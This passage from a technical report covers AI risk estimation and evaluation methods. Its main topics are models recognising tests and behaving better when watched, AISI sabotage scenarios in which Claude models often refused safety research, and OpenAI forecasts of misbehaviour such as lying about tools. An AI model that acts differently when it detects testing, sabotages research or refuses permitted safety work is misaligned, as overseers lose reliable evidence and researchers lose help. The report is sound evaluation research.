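Varying the cost of cybercrime across its range changes the estimate tenfold, but no value in that range brings the estimate for public release below $1 billion. Restricting access to vetted users brings the estimate below that threshold. Anterola and colleagues rank their inputs by whether they could change the verdict, and they put the effect of access restrictions in the highest group because it "decides release verdict".

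The researchers guessed the numbers behind that effect. In the central case, vetted access would exceed the reference level if misuse were about three times as common as they assume. If cybercrime costs $1,000 billion a year, misuse would need to be only 1.6 times as common. Varying one assumption at a time doesn't reveal this combination. A developer planning such a release would learn more from auditing identity checks, stolen accounts and ways around the safeguards than from a better estimate of global cybercrime losses.

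An input can also be very uncertain without changing the conclusion. For attacks on large company networks, Anterola and colleagues set the chance of success at 0.60, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying the ransomware study's estimates for the separate steps gives 0.084. They call the sevenfold gap an open question and keep the higher number. Using the lower one would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52.4 billion, which is still far above $1 billion.

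The total moves so little because nearly three quarters of the estimated harm comes from common attacks such as phishing. That split is also an assumption, because Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type of attack to add up to $500 billion.

### From benchmark tasks to real attacks

The sevenfold gap comes from the weakest step in all of these models, which is inferring an effect on real attacks from a test result. The simulated network is a more realistic test than a set of separate puzzles, but it still doesn't measure crime. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of their factors, so the experts estimate that connection entirely by judgement.

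Phishing had the largest estimated increase in risk from the AI of October 2025, but neither benchmark tests whether a system can deceive people, so the estimators had to infer that ability from hacking tasks and whatever else they knew about AI.

The choice of benchmark may also matter. Human experts' estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty for factors tied to BountyBench than for those tied to Cybench. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or because the tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty. Benchmarks also become too easy as AI systems improve. The best systems solved 55% of Cybench when Murray and colleagues made their estimates. By July 2026, scores were about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues were rejecting the benchmark as too easy.

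Controlled trials could replace some of the expert judgement. Researchers would randomly assign people to attempt a realistic exercise with or without an AI system, then compare the difference in success with the experts' estimates. Jackson and colleagues recommend such trials for checking parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. But trials can't include real state spies or test AI systems that don't exist yet. They also need a comparison group working without AI, which becomes less realistic as AI spreads into ordinary work.

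Trials would mostly improve the estimates of attack success, on which the human and simulated experts already agreed. Both groups could be wrong, so those estimates are still worth testing. But the tenfold gap came from estimates of quantities, such as how many people will take up cybercrime and how often they will attack, and trials would provide little evidence about these.

Those numbers have to come from records of real attacks, which are poor because failed attacks often go unnoticed and victims may keep successful ones quiet. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete figures for how many AI-enabled attacks targeted large financial companies or how many led to data breaches. Verizon's annual report, one of the largest collections of such records, had 1,300 confirmed breaches in the financial sector, but identified only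 50 as breaches of large organisations.

AI developers can also check their own usage logs to see how often people try to use a system for attacks. Jackson and colleagues list such logs among the data that should prompt modelers to revise their assumptions. The logs miss anyone who runs a downloaded system privately, so they give at best a lower limit on the number of attackers. But a developer could still use them to check whether attempts are rising as fast as the experts predicted.

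## Alignment tests and real use: what a few deployment samples can show

Most alignment tests assume that a model behaves in real use as it does in simulated scenarios. Deployment samples, which are records of the system in real use, can also help test this assumption. An alignment test looks at what a model chooses to do when it has a chance to misbehave. For example, evaluators might ask it to run a safety experiment and see whether it secretly sabotages the results. They don't want to risk an experiment that matters, so they invent the company, the files and the colleagues.

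### What happens when a model recognises a test

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests before customers use it 10,000 times. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, and that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time. The assistant passes every test. A misaligned assistant would pass them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the chance that the assistant is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

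This calculation assumes the same failure rate in tests and in real use. Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those. It would fail only one test in 10,000 on average, and pass all 1,000 about 90% of the time. The chance that the assistant is misaligned would fall only from 50% to about 47.5%. If it recognised every test, the chance would stay at 50% however many tests the company ran. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

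Language models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three big developers did better than its predecessors.

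A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may notice and behave the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, tested the second possibility by adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the bias in almost every model.

A model's comments about being tested are weaker evidence. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, and Apollo could not rule out that it behaves better in tests than in deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model mentioned testing at similar rates in safety tests and in real traffic, except on tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. But the report warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. According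 to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model under evaluation mentioned testing so often.

### Separating the task from the environment

A model might recognise a test because the task is unusual or because the environment looks fake. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way to distinguish these two causes. They tested whether GPT-5 and three Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5) would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company.

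In each scenario, another model played the user and made up the output of the assistant's software tools. This setup extended Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research.

To find out whether the models could tell that the scenarios were tests, they built three datasets:

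| Dataset | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Work that AISI staff did with Claude Code | Real |
| Rerun tasks | The same work, as summarised by a language model | Simulated |
| Test scenarios | Research that the model has a chance to sabotage | Simulated |

The rerun tasks involve the same work as real use, so a difference between the two should come from the environment. They share an environment with the test scenarios, so a difference there should come from the task.

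Souly and colleagues showed the Claude models pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On rerun tasks, the early Opus 4.5 was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than guessing. All three could still pick out the test scenarios, often because the work was sensitive. So the environment was fairly convincing, but the models could recognize the tests from the tasks. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar result in open-weight models, whose awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario looked.

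The text of the case study doesn't give the number of records in each dataset, so the 62% is hard to interpret. With 30 pairs, the 95% margin around 50% would be about 18 points either way, and 62% could easily be luck. The margin would shrink to about 10 points with 100 pairs, and 62% would then be evidence that the model was doing better than chance. Accuracy far below 50% would also be a warning sign, because a model that is reliably wrong must be detecting some difference.

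All the real records came from Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulated records of its own work. For the two Opus models, the real and simulated records therefore also came from different models. Li and colleagues, including Souly and Kirk, later had six models judge real-use records from all six, and found that the model that produced a record explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like it seemed. They recommend using real records from the same model family as the model under test.

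There is also no fourth dataset of test scenarios run in a real environment. Without it, nobody can check whether the effect of the task depends on the environment. A sensitive request might make the model only a little suspicious when the tools are real, but very suspicious when the tools' replies look slightly off. Evaluators could collect this data by giving the model working tools in a sealed-off copy of a real project, with a person playing the user.

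A test can still be valid when the model recognises the task as unusual. Souly and colleagues note that if the same sensitive task came up in real use, the model might suspect a test there too, and so behave the same way. But models may rarely get such tasks today, which would leave little real use to check this against.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can avoid suspicious tasks by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI:

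1. They sampled ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
3. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates became the forecast.
4. After release, they graded the new model's real replies in the same way and compared the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

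Replaying was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among types of banned content whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, got 7 right. OpenAI warns that error rates on those prompts don't represent average traffic.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, but some were much worse. These are four of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

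| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was off by a factor of 21 and got the direction of the change wrong. Across all 20 categories, replaying did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. But it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least 1.5-fold. Williams and colleagues improved their method after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at its results, so these forecasts were not purely advance predictions.

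To find the source of the errors, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the replayed and original replies must come from the replay environment or chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

This is compatible with AISI's finding that the environment gave models few clues that it was simulated, because AISI measured whether models could recognise a simulation, while OpenAI measured whether they behaved the same in one as in real use. A model that doesn't recognise a simulation can still behave differently in it if a search tool is missing or returns different results. Showing that models can't recognise a simulation is therefore not enough to show that it predicts their behaviour.

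Agents are harder to replay because they use tools hundreds of times, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools instead. When the imitating model could see only the conversation, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also see the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only copies of online services.

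### Why real-use data are scarce

Most evaluators have far fewer than 1.3 million conversations, partly because of privacy. Even OpenAI's study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI learn from their data, so its forecasts apply best to the conversations that remained.

Outsiders usually have no access to the logs. AISI used records of its own staff's work. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, but the results were still informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent assessors inside AI companies to monitor models in use.

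Evaluators can't sample real use of a new system before its release. They can substitute conversations with its predecessor, but people rarely ask a model for things it can't do, so those conversations contain few requests that test new abilities.

Some failures are also too rare to find. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Developers can turn the failures they do find into tests. OpenAI did this after incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, and says that doing better on the tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But such tests can't show how often failures happen or reveal new kinds of failure.

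Evaluators should therefore save real-use samples for questions they can't answer any other way. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a way to identify those questions before choosing any tests. The evaluators talk to the people who will use, manage or be affected by a system, and turn their concerns into measurable outcomes. They then sort the outcomes into those they can judge from the model's output and those they have to observe in use. They record the results in a Context Brief, along with the assumptions that remain open.

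Their example is a rail operator considering an AI system that ranks job applicants. The operator could test the rankings on old applications, but it would have to watch the system in use to learn whether busy staff just accept the top names or gradually lose the skill of judging applicants themselves. The example is only an illustration, so it doesn't show that the process leads to better decisions.

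### What a run of clean samples proves

Suppose an evaluator has n independent samples of real use and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5% after 30 samples with no failures, and 1.0% after 300. A system that fails one time in eleven could plausibly produce 30 samples without a failure.

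The chatbot introduced at the start had to fail on at most 1% of prohibited requests. To bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 1%, the evaluator would need a sample of 299 real requests without a failure. Even if the true rate is the measured 0.2%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 requests is only 55%, so a small sample can easily fail to show that a safe system meets the limit. With one failure in 300 requests, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the evaluator would need about 470 requests in total, with no second failure, to bring it back below 1%.

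These bounds assume that the samples are independent and the grader catches every failure. If the 300 samples come from 30 people with similar habits, they might carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, which would put the bound near 3%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

Using test samples to draw conclusions about real use also requires assuming that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. If it always behaves well on tests it recognises, only the others provide evidence about real use. Suppose a model shows no bad behaviour in 300 tests but recognises 90% of them. The remaining 30 give an upper bound near 10% on its rate of bad behaviour. Evaluators can't simply pick out those 30, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

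### Varying several assumptions with the same samples

Evaluators may also want to know which part of a simulation changes a model's behaviour. Suppose they suspect the language model that plays the user, the simulated tools, and the use of summaries in place of the original requests. They can run at most 32 conversations, and the model being tested refuses about half of the requests.

They could run 8 conversations with everything real, then 8 more for each of the three changes made alone. Each estimate then compares 8 conversations with 8, and its 95% margin is

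1.96 × √(0.25/8 + 0.25/8) = 0.49

or 49 percentage points either way.

A factorial design instead covers all eight combinations of the three choices, with 4 conversations for each. Half of the 32 have a real user and half a simulated one, and the other two choices are evenly balanced within each half. The evaluators can therefore compare 16 conversations with 16:

1.96 × √(0.25/16 + 0.25/16) = 0.35

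They can do the same for the tools and the requests, because every conversation counts in all three comparisons. Changing one thing at a time would take 64 conversations to get the same precision.

With a margin of 35 points, the evaluators can still detect only very large effects, and reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 384 conversations. The factorial design also averages each effect over the other choices. It can be used to test whether two choices interact, but with 32 conversations the margin for an interaction is 69 points, so evaluators who need to know about interactions need many more conversations.

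In AISI's study of refusals, Souly and colleagues varied whether the research was safety-related, whether it threatened to replace the model, and whether the model playing the user was told to look for misalignment. They ran five of the eight combinations in a full factorial design. The type of research mattered most, and removing the threat made no overall difference. For general research, dropping the instructions to look for misalignment reduced Sonnet 4.5's refusals and slightly increased those of the early Opus 4.5. They didn't drop the instructions for safety research, so the study doesn't show what effect that would have.

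When an evaluation involves more choices, evaluators can pick a setting for each at random instead of testing every combination. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of a scenario this way, including whether the model's goals conflicted with people's. They collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour.

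Neither design helps much when failures are rare. With a 1% failure rate, there is a 72% chance that 32 conversations contain no failures, which leaves nothing to compare. The first scenarios Järviniemi and colleagues tried also typically produced no misbehaviour, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. They tested the changes on random combinations of features to avoid favouring those they expected to matter. Their results can show what makes misbehaviour more likely in such scenarios, but AISI acknowledges the general criticism that searching for bad behaviour leaves its frequency in real use unclear.

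### Getting more from test data

When real samples are scarce, evaluators can combine them with test data. They can reweight the test results to match the mix of tasks in real use. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tests are short tasks with a 1% failure rate, and 100 are long tasks with an 8% failure rate. The overall failure rate is 1.7%. If half of real tasks are long, the reweighted rate is (1% + 8%) / 2 = 4.5%.

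The price is precision, because the 100 long tasks now count for as much as the 900 short ones. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted tests would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Each short task has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each long one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the 1,000 tests give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted tests. If only 5 of the 1,000 had been long, that number would fall to about 20. Even 360 overstates the precision here, because most of the expected failures are in the small group of long tasks. The 95% interval runs from about 1.8% to 7.2%.

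Reweighting needs only the mix of real tasks, so nobody has to grade the real samples. But a sample of 32 would only narrow the share of long tasks to between 33% and 67%, and that uncertainty alone lets the estimated failure rate range from 3.3% to 5.7%. Reweighting also assumes that the model fails long test tasks as often as long real ones. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the reweighted rate will still be too low. Reweighting also cannot account for kinds of task that the tests left out entirely.

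### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

Sometimes an evaluator has plenty of real conversations but can't afford to have people read them. Prediction-powered inference uses a cheap judge on all of them and people on a random few:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all conversations + average of (human label − judge's label) on the few

Suppose the judge flags 6% of 10,000 conversations, and people read 200 of them. In those 200, the judge flags 12 and people find 8 failures, so the correction is (8 − 12)/200, or −2 points, and the estimated failure rate is 4%.

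The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If the judge raises five false alarms and misses one failure, the margin falls from 2.7 points, using the 200 human labels alone, to about 2.4, equivalent to reading 250 conversations. With only one false alarm and one missed failure, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, equivalent to reading about 700. When failures are rare, a judge has to be very accurate before its labels add much precision.

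The method assumes that the human labels are right and that people read a random sample, including conversations the judge passed. AISI's reviewers checked some of the conversations that a language-model judge had flagged for sabotage, and all the ones they checked were false alarms. This check can't reveal sabotage that the judge missed.

Prediction-powered inference also corrects only the labels. If all 10,000 conversations come from tests, it gives a better estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

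### Limiting how different real use can be

An analyst who can't correct for a difference between the tests and real use may still bound it, as with the worst-case bounds for METR's missing tasks. Suppose no kind of conversation is more than 5 times as common in real use as in the tests, and the model behaves the same in both. The real failure rate is then at most 5 times the test rate. For the chatbot, that is 5 × 0.2% = 1%, which is exactly the limit, so a bigger difference could put the real rate above it.

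This kind of bound fails for a model that misbehaves only when it isn't being tested. Its test failure rate is zero, so a bound of five times that rate is also zero, however often the model misbehaves in real use.

The analyst can instead assume that some share of real conversations are unlike anything in the tests and that the chatbot fails in all of them. Even if its failure rate in the rest is exactly 0.2%, the chatbot stays within its limit only if this share is below about 0.8%. If an evaluator checks 32 real conversations and finds that all of them resemble the tests, the share could still be as high as 9%. The evaluator would need about 370 conversations, all resembling the tests, to lower that upper bound to below 0.8%.

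The conclusion then depends on what "resemble" is assumed to mean, because a conversation can look ordinary to a person while containing something that changes how the model behaves.

### Borrowing from earlier systems

Prior information can narrow the range further. Suppose a new model has no failures in 30 samples of real use, and its predecessor failed 3 times in 1,000. An analyst who ignores the predecessor and starts with no opinion about the failure rate gets a 95% upper bound of 9.2%. Counting the predecessor's record in full lowers the bound to about 0.75%. Counting it at a tenth of its weight, as if it were 0.3 failures in 100, gives a bound of about 2.7%.

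If the limit is 1%, the new model passes only when the old record is given more than about half its full weight. The 30 new samples hardly affect the verdict, so the analyst should say how much weight they gave the old record and why.

OpenAI's results suggest roughly how much weight to give a predecessor's record. Many rates barely changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but lying about tools became about three times as common. The record is good evidence that a new model's rate will be roughly similar, but poor evidence that it will stay below a limit only slightly above the old rate. It also doesn't help predict kinds of misbehaviour that the old model never showed.

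### When the range is too wide

If 30 deployment samples contain no failures, defensible assumptions can put the upper bound on the failure rate anywhere from under 1% to over 9%. An evaluator who reports only the lowest bound presents a choice of assumptions as a finding. The failure rate is probably below 10%, but the samples can't show whether it is below the 1% limit.

Thirty samples may still be enough to decide for a company that checks every output before using it, since it might accept a 10% failure rate, but not for a company that wants to let the model run unsupervised.

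The range is even wider for sabotage of safety research. AISI found no sabotage in its scenarios, but the models could tell those scenarios from ordinary work. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls the result encouraging initial evidence and says a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success. The tests put no useful upper bound on how often such a model would sabotage research in real use.

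## Deciding whether another evaluation is worth running

Defensible assumptions can leave a range that extends both above and below the limit, as they did with the 30 clean deployment samples. Whether another evaluation is then worth paying for depends on what someone would do differently after seeing the result. The value of information is how much a decision should improve, on average, if someone reduces some uncertainty before making it. An analyst can compare this value directly with the cost of the evaluation.

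### A release decision

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a system. Release is safe only if some assumption is true, for example that the system behaves in real use as it did in tests. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false. Releasing the system costs $10 million if the assumption is false and nothing if it is true. Holding the system back costs $1 million in either case.

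Releasing has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the company should hold back and lose 10. If it could find out for certain whether the assumption is true, it would release in 80% of cases and lose nothing, and hold back in the other 20%. Its expected loss would be 2, so certainty is worth 10 − 2 = 8. This is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = min E[L(d)] − E[min L(d)]

Here L(d) is the loss from option d, E is the average over everything uncertain, and min is the lowest value across the options. The first term is the expected loss if the company chooses before the uncertainty is resolved, and the second is the expected loss if it chooses afterward. No evaluation can be worth more than the EVPI, so the company should refuse any test that costs more than 8.

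For an imperfect test with result D, the expected value of sample information is

EVSI = min E[L(d)] − E[min E[L(d) | D]]

where E[L(d) | D] is the expected loss once the result is known. Suppose the company can choose between two tests. Both raise a false alarm on 10% of sound systems, but one catches 70% of failures and the other 50%.

| | Catches 70% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result | 78% | 82% |
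| Chance of failure after a clean result | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| Expected loss from releasing after a clean result | 7.7 | 12.2 |
| Best choice after a clean result | Release | Hold back |
| Expected loss with the test | 8.2 | 10 |
| Value of the test | 1.8 | 0 |

After an alarm the company should hold back, whichever test it used. A clean result on the weaker test lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 12%, but releasing only makes sense below 10%. If the company ran the weaker test and released after a clean result, its expected loss would be 11.8, compared with 10 if it ran no test.

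The same arithmetic shows which improvements to a test are worth buying. As long as the company releases after a clean result,

value of the test = 8 × (1 − false alarm rate) − 18 × (1 − detection rate)

Catching 10 percentage points more of the failures is worth 1.8, and cutting the false alarm rate by 10 percentage points is worth 0.8. If better elicitation and more careful grading cost the same, and each would produce one of these improvements, the company should pay for the one that catches more failures.

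Two tests that are worthless on their own can also be worth something together. If the company runs two versions of the 50% test and releases only when both are clean, it catches 75% of failures and raises false alarms on 19% of sound systems. The pair is worth about 2. These figures assume that the tests miss failures independently. If they miss the same failures, the second test adds nothing.

### An assumption that moves the estimate but not the decision

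The expected value of perfect information about a single assumption X is

EVPPI(X) = min E[L(d)] − E[min E[L(d) | X]]

So far only one assumption has been in doubt, so its EVPPI equals the EVPI, 8. Suppose the company is also unsure how bad a failure would be. The loss might be 60 or 140, with equal probability, so the average is still 100. The expected loss from releasing is then either 12 or 28. Learning the severity would raise or lower the estimate of 20 by 40%, but the company would hold back in either case because both figures are above 10. The EVPPI of severity is therefore zero.

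Similarly, changing the value for global cybercrime losses in Anterola and colleagues' risk model moved the estimate tenfold but didn't bring public release below the reference level. Sobol indices can't show whether an input would change a decision, because they only divide the variance of an estimate among its inputs.

An assumption with an EVPPI of zero can become worth learning once the company learns something else. After a clean result on the 70% test, releasing has an expected loss of 4.6 if a failure would cause a loss of 60 and 10.8 if it would cause a loss of 140, so the best decision now depends on severity. Learning severity as well as the test result raises the total value from 1.8 to 2.1. Analysts should therefore check important pairs of assumptions before dropping every assumption with an EVPPI of zero.

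For the assumptions that remain, the analyst calculates the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for each affordable test and subtracts the test's cost. A design study predicts how precise a planned evaluation would be, and EVSI estimates what that precision is worth. The calculation has to reflect what the test would actually measure. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies funding AI projects, gives the example of a shadow run, which records an AI system's errors but not the value it would add. A shadow run therefore has zero EVSI for the question of value, even if the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is large, but a company might still fund one to learn about risk.

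### Who can act on the result, and how soon

A test is also worthless if nobody can act on what it finds. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) proves this for a company that monitors a deployed AI agent. In a simple example from the paper, an agent has a fault in one of two parts, with equal probability. The fault costs 10, and repairing either part costs 1.

- If engineers have time for one repair, guessing gains 4 on average and knowing which part is faulty gains 9, so the information is worth 5.
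- If they have time for both repairs, they can fix everything and gain 8, so the information is worth only 1.
- If they have no time for repairs, it is worth nothing.

Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews in batches about every two weeks, but the firm deployed changes only three times. That suggests the firm was limited more by engineers' time than by a lack of findings, although bundling many changes into each release would produce the same pattern.

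Evaluation results also go out of date. The agent's measured reliability moved between deployments, for reasons the firm's records don't explain. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest deployment effect had happened. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks. When sampling noise is small, they find that the best interval between evaluations is

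interval = √(2 × cost of an evaluation / (rate of drift × cost of being wrong))

so evaluations that cost four times as much should run half as often. They didn't know the firm's costs, so they could not calculate the interval for this agent.

### Whether a clinical risk model needs another study

Medical researchers have used these methods for longer. A clinical risk model predicts a patient's chance of some event. Before doctors rely on it in a new population, researchers usually validate it on patients from that population. In *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked when one such study is enough.

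Their model predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They fitted it to 17,796 patients outside the United States from a large trial called GUSTO-I, then tested it on 500 American patients from the same trial. Doctors could use the model to decide who gets more aggressive treatment, treat everyone that way, or treat no one. The paper compares these strategies by net benefit:

net benefit = share treated who would die − share treated who would survive × z / (1 − z)

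The threshold z is the risk above which treatment is justified. When z is 2%, z / (1 − z) is 1/49, so 49 unnecessary treatments count as much as one missed death.

Using the model had a net benefit of 0.0692, compared with 0.0672 for treating everyone. That difference depends on very few patients. Based on counts in a later paper that appears to use the same sample, the model would spare 147 survivors the treatment but miss 2 of the 43 patients who died. In the net benefit calculation, sparing those 147 counts the same as treating three patients who would die, so the net gain is equivalent to treating one more such patient in 500.

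The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.0050 to 0.0055, so a significance test would call it inconclusive. Sadatsafavi and colleagues instead calculated the EVPI:

1. Draw 500 patients from the sample with replacement.
2. Calculate the net benefit of all three strategies in the new sample.
3. Record how far the best strategy beats using the model, which is zero when the model is best.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and average the recorded gains.

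The model was best in 75.9% of the samples, and treating everyone was best in the other 24.1%. The average gain from knowing which was better, called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), was 0.0005 per decision. Across the roughly 800,000 heart attacks Americans have each year, that gain is equivalent to avoiding 400 missed deaths or 19,600 unnecessary treatments. Doctors should use the model for now, and another study looks worthwhile, particularly since validation studies often reuse existing records. When the researchers used all 23,034 American patients, the EVPI at this threshold fell to zero.

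*The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) calculates how large the next study should be. With somewhat different starting assumptions, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was 0.00125. A study of 1,000 patients would capture 0.00101 of that, and going beyond 4,000 would add little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the EVPI was zero because using the model was clearly the best strategy. More data would have measured the model's accuracy more precisely, but no result would have changed what doctors should do.

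Measuring a model's performance precisely can take far more data than identifying the best strategy. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that predicts which hospitalised COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. The model's calibration slope shows whether its predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. Being 90% sure of measuring the slope precisely enough takes 1,181 patients, while being 90% sure of identifying the best strategy takes only 306. The paper recommends 522, because increasing the sample from 522 to 1,181 adds only 8.8% to the expected gain.

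None of the three papers compares these gains with what a study costs. The gains are measured in patients, and converting them to money would require a much larger model of treatments and their long-term effects.

### Choosing which comparisons to buy for a human–agent team

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies the idea of aiming an evaluation at a decision to AI. Suppose a company has engineers working with a coding agent. Keeping them together makes sense only if the team does better than both the engineers alone and the agent alone, but the company sees only the team's results. To learn more, it can pay for replays, in which a person or the agent redoes a task alone.

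Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six datasets on doctors reading chest X-rays or diagnosing melanoma. In all six, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. A study that compared these teams only with unaided doctors would have supported keeping the teams. On a coding benchmark, however, people working with an AI agent did best, with a 31% success rate, compared with 19% for people alone and under 1% for the agent alone.

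Their method, TEAM-DESIGN, starts with a small pilot in which the team, the person and the agent all do every task. It then gives each remaining task two replay probabilities, one for the person and one for the agent:

replay probability = √(weight × unpredictability / (budget multiplier × margin² × cost))

Unpredictability is how poorly the pilot predicts the missing result for that kind of task. The margin is the team's estimated lead over that alternative, minus any lead the company requires. The method adjusts the weights to favour whichever comparison is harder to settle, and it adjusts the budget multiplier so that the cost of the replays matches the company's budget. With the weights fixed, a replay that costs four times as much is half as likely to be chosen. The company keeps the team only if the lower confidence bounds on both leads are above the required level.

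In the main simulation, the team succeeds on 74% of tasks, the person on 70% and the agent on 58%. The lead over the person is therefore much harder to establish. There are 3,000 tasks and money for 1,200 replays. Khosravi and Huo compared their method with Neyman allocation, a standard approach that considers unpredictability and cost but not the margin, and with spreading the money evenly. These are the percentages of simulations in which each method concluded that the team beats both:

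| Simulation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over the person is much smaller | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both leads are equally small | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Human replays cost five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| Team is no better than the person (false claims) | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

The method helps when one comparison is much harder than the other. When they are equally hard, favouring one gains nothing, and errors in the pilot make the method perform worse than the simpler methods.

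The pilot in these simulations was also large. It covered 500 tasks and took 1,000 runs on top of the 1,200. A second simulation counted the pilot towards the budget, and the advantage remained. When the two leads differed most, TEAM-DESIGN needed 26,000 measurements for an 80% chance of the right verdict, while a design meant to learn as much as possible about both leads needed 40,000. With equal leads and a 70% target, TEAM-DESIGN needed more measurements than the other design, 52,000 against 40,000.

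TEAM-DESIGN doesn't account for the cost of a wrong decision, so it can't determine whether a company should buy any replays. In a simulation based on the X-ray data, with the lead over the AI set very low, even replaying every case established both leads only 9% of the time. A company that predicted this might reasonably decide not to buy any replays.

### When to pay for the expensive grader

The same question comes up in grading. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often an evaluator with a cheap judge should also pay for an expensive one. If the choice is random, the best share to send to the expensive grader is

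share = √((cheap cost / expensive cost) × judge error / (label variance − judge error))

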